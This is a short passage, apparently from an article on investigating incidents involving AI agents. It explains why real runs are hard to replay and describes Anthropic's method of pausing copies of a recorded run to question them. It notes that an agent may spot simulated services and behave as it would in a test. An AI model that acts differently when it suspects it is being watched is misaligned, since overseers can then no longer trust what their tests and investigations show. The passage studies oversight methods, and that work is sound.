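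Real incidents are also the hardest to replay. Investigators need at least the complete transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Any live services the agent used may have changed since, and nobody can repeat an attack on another company's systems to see whether the agent would have labelled its files differently. Investigators could have another language model simulate the services' responses, but the agent might notice and behave as it would in a test. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by stopping copies of a recorded run and asking them questions, without letting them act any further. This method can show what the agent would say next, but not how the overseer would have reacted.
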